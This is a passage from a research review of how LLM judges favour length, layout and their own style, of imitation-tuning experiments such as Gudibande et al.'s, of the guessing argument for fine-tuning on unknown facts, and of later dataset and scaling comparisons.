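| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
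| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that, between two equally strong models, one unit of the normalised length difference raises the win rate from 50% to 56%, a gain of about 43 Elo points. Lists seem to matter much more when the regression leaves out length, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Layout has a small average effect, but it can matter for a particular model. Controlling for layout alone moved GPT-4o-mini down to 11th, while controlling for length alone moved it only to 8th.

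### Style against factual accuracy

Length and layout are easy to measure, but they are only part of style. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared how much factual errors and changes in manner lower a model's score. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a model judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. They took the answers of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, made one type of change at a time to all of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

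| Change made to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Wording made bland and repetitive | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Tone made sarcastic | 96% |

The comparison is slightly uneven, because sarcasm affects every sentence of an answer while one wrong fact leaves the rest intact. But some of the changed facts reversed the answer's point, for example by turning "always" into "never", and a 13% fall is small for an error like that.

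Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to score five criteria separately and give an overall verdict. Across models, the style score correlated with the verdict at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence than the results from the altered answers, because each judge gave both the scores and the verdict, and its verdict may have influenced its style score.

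They also found a case in which a model judge's score rose while knowledge fell. After instruction tuning a Llama 3 8B model on a dataset called Magpie, they trained it further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its score on Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a model judge, rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average on tests of world knowledge, which have answer keys, fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Safety improved by 5 points and instruction following by about 2, so the training improved more than style, but the judge's score did not reflect the lost knowledge.

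### Judges related to the teacher

Model judges may also favour text that resembles their own. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and for Claude-v1 the difference was 25%. They had too little data to tell whether this was a real bias. If it is, it could also favour imitation models, which may have learned to write like the judge.

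Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this directly. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. Suppose a student's win rate is $W_{\text{own}}$ when its own teacher judges and $W_{\text{other}}$ when the rival student's teacher judges. The student's advantage is

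$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}, \qquad \bar{W} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2},$$

and the preference leakage score is the average advantage of the two students. If each student wins 62% of comparisons before its own teacher and 38% before the other's, the score is $(62 - 50)/50 = 24\%$.

For students built on Mistral 7B, the bias score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, and 16.4% with Llama and Gemini. It was close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two models have similar preferences. The bias was also weaker when the teacher and judge were less closely related.

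| Relation of the judge to the teacher | Example | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o judges GPT-4o's student | 23.6% |
| Same family and series | GPT-4 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student | 2.8% |

Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style but keep the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Leakage was strongest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models may be able to learn only features that recur throughout the data, such as format.

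Several early tests had GPT-4 judge Vicuna and Alpaca, both trained on the output of OpenAI models. In most cases the judge and the teacher were related but different models, and the table suggests a fairly small bias for such pairs. An exception is the version of Vicuna-7B trained on 3,000 selected conversations, because GPT-4 both produced those conversations and gave the MT-Bench scores. This version gained far more on MT-Bench than on the MMLU exam, and leakage may have contributed to the difference. Its effect can't be subtracted, because Li and colleagues measured it in comparisons between pairs of answers, while GPT-4 scored the MT-Bench answers one at a time.

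Li and colleagues also looked at existing comparisons that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Measured against the human verdicts, GPT-4 wrongly favoured that model more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points. This gap could reflect a general preference for long answers as well as leakage. On AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, the three Vicuna models ranked only slightly higher than in the human votes of Chatbot Arena, by an average of 1.33 places.

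Leakage cannot explain why Vicuna, Koala and Alpaca ranked above untuned LLaMA in the Arena, because people cast those votes. It also does not affect the human ratings that the Alpaca and Koala teams collected. Both sets of results could still reflect the raters' own preferences for length, layout and confidence.

### What the corrections take away

These corrections remove some things that are useful to the reader. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. People also like longer answers. In *PARIKSHA*'s (2024) multilingual comparisons, when one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, model judges chose it about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often.

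Longer answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits perceived quality into desirability, which covers qualities such as consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. A fuller explanation adds information as well as length, while padding adds little information. Length control treats padding and fuller explanations alike, since it estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. LMSYS acknowledges that style control has the same problem, since showing the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better.

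*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, explains how the Arena's operators have since extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. The operators warn that a positive tone may also correlate with better answers.

Clear structure is probably a real benefit too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models' preferences with people's, using pairs of answers that differ in one feature. The two diverge by only about 15% on structure, but by more than 50% on jargon and vagueness. Similarly, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that capable judges often favour their own answers because those answers are better, though they still show a harmful preference for their own answers on questions they get wrong.

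Uncorrected votes may be the better guide for someone choosing a chatbot, since readable answers are part of what they want. But they are a poor guide to whether training data made a model more capable, and they can be a poor guide to safety. In the medical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers were longer and tended to score lower on the criteria that matter most for patients' safety.

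### Judges in 2026

Current judges have lost some of these biases and reversed another. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave the same comparisons to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any of the 2026 judges. These figures are what remained after subtracting the changes seen when the same prompt was repeated.

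They also altered one answer in each pair and measured how often the judges still chose the better one.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | 2026 judges (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding the worse answer | 86% → 72% | 99% → 97% | 97% → 98% |
| Padding the better answer | 86% → 95% | 99% → 95% | 97% → 85% |
| Emotional tone in the better answer | 87% → 71% | 99% → 38% | 97% → 30% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the 2026 judges penalise it, sometimes so heavily that they reject the better answer. They react even more strongly to a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the rewriting may also have made answers less clear. The original answers in these pairs differed mainly in clarity, so some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable.

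Other results from 2026 are more mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in *Reliability without Validity* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first and second answers almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 points from an even split. The correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This is surprisingly low, since *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports a strong link between length and win rate on the same benchmark for both people and GPT-4. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and do not claim that the bias has gone.

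In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges tended to choose longer answers, and only Claude Sonnet 4 tended to choose shorter ones. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Fewer recent studies have tested whether judges favour text like their own, the bias that matters most for student models trained on a judge's answers. Lukassen and colleagues did not test it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of judges that handle both images and text, found that they still tended to score their own answers higher.

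## Experiments that weigh more imitation data against a larger base model

Raters and model judges often overlook errors, so an experiment on capability also needs tests with answer keys. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues, most of whom had worked on Koala, compared the effects of adding imitation data and using a larger base model. They trained a series of models to imitate ChatGPT, asked people to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's, and tested the models on standard benchmarks.

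### Near parity in the ratings

Their broad dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, contains only ChatGPT's answers. The researchers started with 90,000 conversations from ShareGPT and kept about 50,000 after removing duplicates and non-English text. They added 27,000 answers from the public question collection that Koala had used, leaving out the human answers that Koala had included. The last 10,000 examples came from Discord servers where people could chat with ChatGPT bots.

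The requests were varied. The researchers compared each one with the most similar other request in the dataset, and the overlap in wording averaged 8%. The average was 61% in a similarly sized sample of an academic instruction collection. Repetitive prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The base models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion). The imitation data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and each model trained on its data once.

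About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Three workers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers left out coding prompts, which crowd workers can't check reliably, and prompts that closely resembled the training data.

The workers rated about 70% of the 13B imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Because that figure includes ties, two equally good models could both reach it. If raters call a tie in a share $t$ of comparisons, each model is rated equal or better in $t + (1-t)/2$ of them, which is 70% when $t$ is 40%. On this evidence, a cheap training run had come close to matching ChatGPT, much as Vicuna's makers had reported.

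Adding more imitation data hardly changed the ratings, but using a larger base model raised them. Ratings by GPT-4 showed the same two trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

### Flat or falling benchmark scores

The researchers tested the same models on four benchmarks: MMLU, Natural Questions (short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia), HumanEval (writing small programs) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The models trained on ShareGPT-Mix did no better than their base model on any of them and did worse on some, and training on more data didn't improve their scores.

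Gudibande and colleagues' flat MMLU curve is at odds with the Vicuna models' gains on MMLU. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Vicuna was trained on about seven times as much text as their largest run, counting repeated passes. Their curve may be flat only for the amounts of training they tried.

They also tried local imitation. They took ten question-answer pairs from the Natural Questions validation set, then repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of them and asked for similar but distinct pairs. This produced 6,000 short questions with answers of a few words.

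| Model | Accuracy on Natural Questions | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 17 | – |
| LLaMA-7B, broad imitation | 10 | −50% |
| LLaMA-7B, targeted imitation | 22 | 36% |
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 20 | – |
| LLaMA-13B, broad imitation | 15 | −45% |
| LLaMA-13B, targeted imitation | 27 | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – |

The 13B base model scored 11 points below the teacher. Training on the targeted data closed 7 of those points, while training on the broad data widened the gap by 5. A second targeted dataset, made up of ChatGPT's summaries, also worked better than the broad data for summarization.

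The targeted data probably helped LLaMA put facts it already had into the form the benchmark accepts, since 6,000 examples can't contain the answers to most of the test questions. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so if the reference is "Frank Sinatra", a friendly sentence that includes his name scores nothing. A chatty style would therefore lower the broad imitation models' scores even if they had lost no facts. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines in the table to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

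### What the imitation models did learn

Gudibande and colleagues tracked five measures of style, including the use of lists, as they increased the amount of imitation data. The last column shows ChatGPT compared with itself, which gives a rough ceiling.

| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M | 150M | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
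| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In style, training on 150 million tokens of imitation data closed 97% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT for lists and 94% for length. Tone had reached the ceiling by 20 million tokens. On Natural Questions, the same 150-million-token dataset widened the gap between the two models.

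Gudibande and colleagues also tested toxicity by giving the models prompts that tend to draw out offensive text and scoring the replies with an automatic detector. The imitation models' replies were less toxic than LLaMA's, and more imitation data reduced toxicity further, because the models had learned from ChatGPT to decline such requests. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT carefully to do this, and the imitation models learned it with little extra work. The researchers consider this a real use of imitation for anyone who already has a strong base model and wants to avoid the cost of annotation.

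### Does the base model matter most?

From these results, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues concluded in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that better base models would do more for open models than further imitation. The first version of the paper was blunter, calling imitation "a false promise" and holding that only an "unwieldy" amount of imitation data or a more capable base model could close the gap with proprietary models. The later conference version, which added GSM8K and the summarisation tests, grants that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output. It drops the word "unwieldy" but still recommends better base models.

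That recommendation is based on scores that rose steadily from the 1.5B model to the 7B and then the 13B. The researchers acknowledge that they use size as a proxy for quality, since better pretraining data or methods could also improve a base model. The comparison includes only three models, and the smallest, GPT-2, dates from 2019. OpenAI trained it on different and much less text than Meta used for LLaMA, so the rise from 1.5B to 7B combines the effects of size and pretraining.

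Only the comparison between the 7B and 13B models stays within one model family. Moving from 7B to 13B raised the Natural Questions score by 3 points without tuning and by 5 points with tuning on either dataset. Tuning on the targeted data raised the 7B model's score by 5 points, to 22, and the 13B model's by 7. The untuned 13B model scored 20, so for this single narrow task, a few thousand targeted examples helped more than nearly doubling the number of parameters. The case for a larger base model is much stronger in broad imitation, where more data did not improve results on any benchmark.

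The claim that better base models help more than extra imitation data also doesn't account for cost. Pretraining LLaMA-13B took about 700 times as many processor-hours as tuning Vicuna. Choosing a larger base model is good advice for someone who can download one, because they pay only the extra cost of running it. The advice is less obvious for a group that would have to do the pretraining itself.

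The experiment shows only that adding more of ChatGPT's answers stopped helping. It can't show whether a model learns more or less from them than from people's answers, because it doesn't include a dataset of human answers to the same prompts.

Gudibande and colleagues also caution that ChatGPT's pretraining data is secret and may have contained some of the test questions, which would inflate its scores. If, say, 3 of ChatGPT's 31 points on Natural Questions came from contamination, the targeted data would have closed 7 points of a true gap of 8. They also note that they used the teacher's outputs only for instruction tuning, although the teacher could also have rated a student's answers for reinforcement learning, and that they collected data in simple ways. Microsoft's Orca, released within weeks of the paper, was instead trained on much fuller explanations from GPT-4.

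### Teaching a model to guess

Gudibande and colleagues also warned that imitating a stronger model might do harm, because training on answers that contain facts the weaker model doesn't know may teach it to guess.

Leo Gao made the argument more than a year before Alpaca, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), about models that imitate people. Suppose the person being imitated knows some fact $h$ and the model does not. The best the model can do is to produce each answer $x$ with probability

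$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h),$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability that the model itself gives to each possible value of the fact. This amounts to drawing a value at random and then answering as if it were known. Take a model that puts a town in Ohio with probability 0.6 and in Texas with probability 0.4. Its teacher knows where the town is and states it flatly. The student that imitates this teacher best will say "Ohio" six times in ten and "Texas" four times in ten. It will never express doubt, because the teacher never did.

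Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, retold a version of the argument from a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI and applied it to imitation models. The argument concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory, not tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. If the model already contains the answer, training on the question teaches it to retrieve that answer. If it doesn't, the model may memorise this one answer, which helps little, or it may learn to make answers up in general. The trainer can't easily avoid this because nobody knows exactly which facts a model contains.

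An open base model trained on ChatGPT's answers may learn to invent answers to questions that only ChatGPT could answer, and to decline questions that it could have answered but ChatGPT could not. Goldberg's remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and made-up ones tend to score badly.

A reader commenting on Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, instruction-tuned models made things up less often than their base models. But those results covered tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, and Goldberg's argument doesn't cover such tasks.

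### Testing the guessing argument

Testing the argument requires finding out which questions the base model can already answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this for Google's base model PaLM 2-S, using questions drawn from the public database Wikidata. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, or 170 answers per question in total.

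| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always correct | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes correct | 23% |
| Weakly known | Correct only in some random samples | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% |

They then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. A drop in accuracy would mean tuning had made it worse at using that knowledge.

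The model learned unknown facts far more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples before training made almost no difference if training stopped at that point. After 50 passes the model could reproduce every training answer, and by then the unknown examples had clearly lowered its accuracy on outside questions.

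Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression,

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. Suppose half the examples are unknown. Once the model has learned all the known half and none of the rest, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6%. Learning the rest as well brings it down to 36.4%, slightly below where it would be if the model had learned neither half.

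The most extreme dataset contained only unknown facts. At the best stopping point, the model correctly answered 96% of the highly known test questions, for which the base model's most likely answer had always been right. After 50 passes, that figure fell to 56%. The harm also spread to kinds of question that did not appear in the training data. This fits the idea that the model had learned to give unsupported answers, rather than just some confusing facts about places.

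A further experiment supports the same reading. In a dataset with half its facts unknown, the researchers replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". The tuned model then answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right, and extra training no longer lowered that accuracy. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, while wrong ones fell from 57% to 22%. The model often declined to answer instead of guessing, but whether that is worth the lost correct answers depends on the use.

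The argument seems right, provided that training lasts long enough for the model to absorb the unknown facts. Guessing is therefore a doubtful explanation for the imitation models' losses on Natural Questions, because those models saw their data only once. A change of style is more likely, although the two experiments used different models and settings. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model, on one-phrase answers, with no ordinary chat data in the mix. Later evidence on the mechanism comes from *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which reports that the words of a newly learned answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

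Among examples of known facts, tuning on the highly known ones gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, and tuning on the maybe-known ones gave 43.6%. The answers had the same format in both cases, so tuning must have done more than teach the format. It made the model better at recalling facts it had only partly learned.

### Are facts harder to teach than style?

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, began with a contrast much like the one in the imitation experiments. For each of ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, they tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on a few hundred chats rewritten in that tone. Another model matched the resulting answers to the right tones 96% of the time. When they tuned Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about 2024 events that happened after its training data ended, it correctly answered only 11% of questions about those events.

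But the two tasks differ in more than whether they teach style or facts. By their estimate, a tone amounts to about 5 bits of information, whereas the articles contain hundreds of separate facts. Also, only the tone data had the same question-and-answer format as the test.

Zhao and colleagues varied these things separately in nearly 4,000 further runs. Models learned facts much better from question-answer pairs than from articles. They learned facts about a character they were supposed to play roughly as well as facts about a real thing, although playing a character is closer to what people usually mean by style. Numbers were harder to teach than categories, and the models were poor at using new facts inside a longer chain of reasoning.

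The small amount of instruction data is the more likely reason a student model doesn't learn its teacher's facts, since a typical fact appears in only one record, while a formatting habit appears in many. The form of the data isn't the obstacle, because it already comes as questions and answers. Gudibande and colleagues similarly called it unreasonable to expect a dataset a thousand times smaller than the pretraining text to make up for what LLaMA lacked.

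### A scaling law for tuning data and model size

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured the trade-off between tuning data and model size more systematically. They pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters by a single recipe, then tuned them on translation and news summarisation with up to 25 million examples. The loss on test data roughly followed

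$$L = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $D$ is the number of tuning examples and $X$ is either the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining text. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large these became, and $A$ is a constant. A bigger exponent means that increasing that quantity helps more. These are the exponents when tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, along with the increase in tuning data that would match a doubling of model size.

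| Task | Model size | Pretraining text | Tuning data | Tuning data needed to match a doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 11 times |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 5 times |
| Summarisation in four languages | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 7 times |

In English–German translation, doubling the model's size cuts the part of the loss above $E$ by about 30% ($2^{-0.52} \approx 0.70$), while doubling the tuning data cuts it by about 10% ($2^{-0.15} \approx 0.90$). Getting the 30% cut from data alone would take about 11 times as much tuning data, because the data must grow by a factor $k$ with $k^{0.15} = 2^{0.52}$, which gives $k = 2^{0.52/0.15} \approx 11$.

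These figures support Gudibande and colleagues' claim that a larger base model helps, but not the idea that more tuning data soon stops helping, since the loss kept falling into the millions of examples. The tasks were narrow and the data matched them, so the setup is closer to targeted imitation than to ShareGPT-Mix. The training answers were also ordinary translations and summaries, not a teacher model's outputs.

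More pretraining text can also improve a base model without enlarging it, but doubling the text helped only about as much as multiplying the tuning data by two and a half. The ways of improving a base model therefore differed greatly in value, and enlarging it helped most of those tested. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining text on 1B models only, using snapshots from partway through a single training run, which they acknowledge is not ideal. They also doubt whether the law extends to open-ended writing, and its predictions for the 16B English–Chinese model were poor.

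Tuning all the parameters also usually made the models worse at learning from worked examples in the prompt, and more tuning data often made them worse at it. Gudibande and colleagues put such examples in their prompts for MMLU, Natural Questions and GSM8K, so some of the declines they saw may have come from this weakness rather than from anything particular to ChatGPT's answers.

### Newer base models and larger datasets

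Experiments from 2025 and 2026 repeat only parts of this comparison. *Infinity Instruct* (2025) describes tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on increasing amounts of instruction data. Scores for conversation and basic skills rose throughout, especially fast on GSM8K and the harder maths benchmark MATH. The researchers added the examples with the best reward-model scores first, so the gains continued even as the quality of the new data presumably fell.

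The GSM8K result contrasts with the flat curve from 2023. The most likely reason is that a large part of the newer dataset covers the skills GSM8K tests, whereas ShareGPT-Mix contained whatever people happened to ask ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues had found that models improve on tasks their data covers well, and a broad dataset can still cover mathematics thoroughly. The difference could also come from Qwen2.5 being a much newer base model. Because the experiment used only one base model, it can't separate the two explanations.

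*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) covers more base models than earlier work. It reports on over 1,000 tuned models, made by training many base models on many datasets for code, mathematics and general tasks. Some datasets helped with the same tasks whatever the base model, while the effects of others varied substantially between base models. A result from two sizes of LLaMA may therefore not hold for another model family. How well a base model predicted the training text was often a better guide to the benefit of tuning than how similar the text looked to the benchmark.

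Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a dataset much closer in size to the pretraining data, and didn't know whether anyone could build one. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) built instruction data on that scale, though not by imitation. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates, matched these to web documents, and had small models fill in the blanks and pick out the answers. At least 80% of the text in each answer had to come directly from the document, so the knowledge in the resulting dataset of over a billion question-answer pairs came mostly from people's writing rather than from a teacher model.

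One experiment compared 1.8B models pretrained from scratch on about 300 billion tokens of either question-and-answer pairs or the original documents. On MixEval, a collection of academic benchmark questions, the model trained on pairs scored 33.0 and the one trained on documents scored 24.0. This comparison somewhat favours the pairs, because the test used the same question-and-answer template as their training data. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on question-answer data from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC project, which scored 27.1.

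Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison with the full Nemotron-CC mixture at 300 million, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their data gave better results for the same number of training tokens. At this scale, instruction data replaces the pretraining text instead of being a small addition to a base model.

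## Experiments that keep the base model and change the data

Gudibande and colleagues mostly varied the amount of one kind of data. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) instead tuned the same base model, LLaMA 13B, on twelve different public datasets. People wrote the answers in five of them, and language models wrote those in the other seven. The researchers put all the data into one conversational format.

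They then ran six tests. Five have answer keys: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (with ten attempts per problem), Big-Bench Hard (23 difficult reasoning tasks) and TyDi QA (questions in 11 languages, each with a passage that contains the answer). The sixth is the first version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with text-davinci-003's. The table shows some of the results and the mean of the five answer-key tests.

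| Training data | Answers written by | MMLU | GSM8K | TyDi QA | HumanEval | Mean of five | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 33.6 | – |
| CoT (worked solutions) | People | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 6.0 |
| Flan V2 (academic tasks) | People | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 35.1 | 3.2 |
| Dolly | People | 45.6 | 18.0 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 13.7 |
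| Open Assistant | People | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 58.1 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 32.5 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | Chatbots | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of human sets | People | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 40.1 | 35.0 |
| Human and model mixture | Both | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 56.5 |

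No dataset was best on every test, because each mainly improved the skills it covered. Training on the worked solutions nearly tripled the GSM8K score, but GPT-4 almost never preferred the resulting model's answers. The model trained on the mixture of human and model data had the highest average score, though it came first on only two of the six tests.

Of the seven model-generated datasets, only ShareGPT raised the mean score above that of the untuned model. Three of the five human datasets did, though Dolly only barely. This doesn't show that people write better training answers, because several of the human datasets come from academic benchmarks, and their answers of 30 to 50 tokens closely resemble the ones that score well on the tests. On TyDi QA, which grades answers by their overlap with a short reference answer, all seven model-generated datasets lowered the score and four of the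 five human datasets raised it. The exception was Open Assistant, which contains long conversational answers written by people, so the form of the answers seems to matter more here than who wrote them. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the models lost some of their ability in other languages, since many of the datasets are almost entirely in English.

Two of the datasets allow a closer comparison, because GPT4-Alpaca reuses Alpaca's instructions with new answers from GPT-4. Training on GPT-4's answers raised scores by 7 points on GSM8K, 7 on HumanEval, 2 on MMLU and 41 on AlpacaEval, but lowered the TyDi QA score by 8. The average answer in the training data also grew from 65 to 162 tokens. Across the datasets, the AlpacaEval score had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers.

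Human experts sometimes disagreed with GPT-4's evaluations. GPT-4 gave a 7B model tuned on the combined mixture a win rate of 48.6%, compared with 43.4% for a 65B model tuned on the human mixture. But when the experts judged each answer on its own, they found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often.

A student model can also show a habit more strongly than its teacher does. On prompts meant to draw out hateful text, the 13B model tuned on GPT4-Alpaca gave toxic replies 1.2% of the time, compared with 10.6% for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues think such models overlearned how to refuse.

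### Smaller gains for larger models

Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA models of four sizes on the combined mixture. Treating ChatGPT as the teacher in the shares below is an approximation, because the data came from people and several OpenAI models.

| Model | MMLU | Share of gap closed | GSM8K | Share of gap closed | Big-Bench Hard | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.5 → 44.8 | 37% | 10.0 → 25.0 | 23% | 33.0 → 38.5 | 17% |
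| 13B | 42.3 → 49.3 | 27% | 14.5 → 40.5 | 42% | 39.3 → 43.3 | 15% |
| 30B | 54.6 → 57.7 | 23% | 36.0 → 53.0 | 43% | 49.5 → 51.9 | 14% |
| 65B | 58.7 → 59.2 | 5% | 50.0 → 59.0 | 35% | 58.1 → 54.4 | −46% |

On MMLU, the gain falls from 13 points to half a point as the models get larger. Having less room to improve can't fully explain this, because the larger models also close a smaller share of the gap. A better explanation is that tuning partly taught the small models how to take the test. Without worked examples in the prompt, Wang and colleagues measured 42.3 for the untuned 13B model and 49.3 for the tuned one. With five examples, Zheng and colleagues had measured 47.0 for the untuned model, most of the way to the tuned score. The comparison is rough, because the two groups' test set-ups may differ in other ways.

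The untuned 65B model matched its tuned version on MMLU and TyDi QA and beat it by almost 4 points on Big-Bench Hard. Wang and colleagues conclude that tuning does not improve capabilities that are already strong and can damage them. In mathematics, however, tuning improved GSM8K results at all sizes, even though the untuned models also saw eight worked examples before each question. This is probably because the tuning mixture contains so many worked solutions.

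Wang and colleagues also used the same mixture to tune four models of about 7 billion parameters, which gives a cleaner test of the base model than the one by Gudibande and colleagues. The mean over the five answer-key tests was 21.4 for OPT (pretrained on 180 billion tokens), 26.7 for Pythia (300 billion), 36.2 for LLaMA (1 trillion) and 43.4 for LLaMA-2 (2 trillion). LLaMA-2 7B scored slightly higher than the older LLaMA 13B, so better pretraining helped about as much as doubling the model's size.

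### Choosing examples by accuracy or by length

A mediocre dataset may contain a smaller, better one. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 records from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 preferred LLaMA models tuned on these records to those tuned on either the full set or 9,229 random records. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may favor similar answers, but human judges also preferred the models tuned on the filtered data. In 160 comparisons between 13B models, the filtered-data model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64.

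Scores on the answer-key tests hardly changed. For the 13B models, dropping 82% of the data lowered the MMLU score by 1.8 points and changed the other three scores by less than a point. HumanEval rose from 15.74 to 15.86, a difference of less than one of its 164 problems. Training on the filtered records gave higher scores than training on random ones on all four tests, by up to 2 points, so the accuracy ratings had some value. But the filter removed a larger share of the coding records, 88%, and coding was one of the skills that did not improve.

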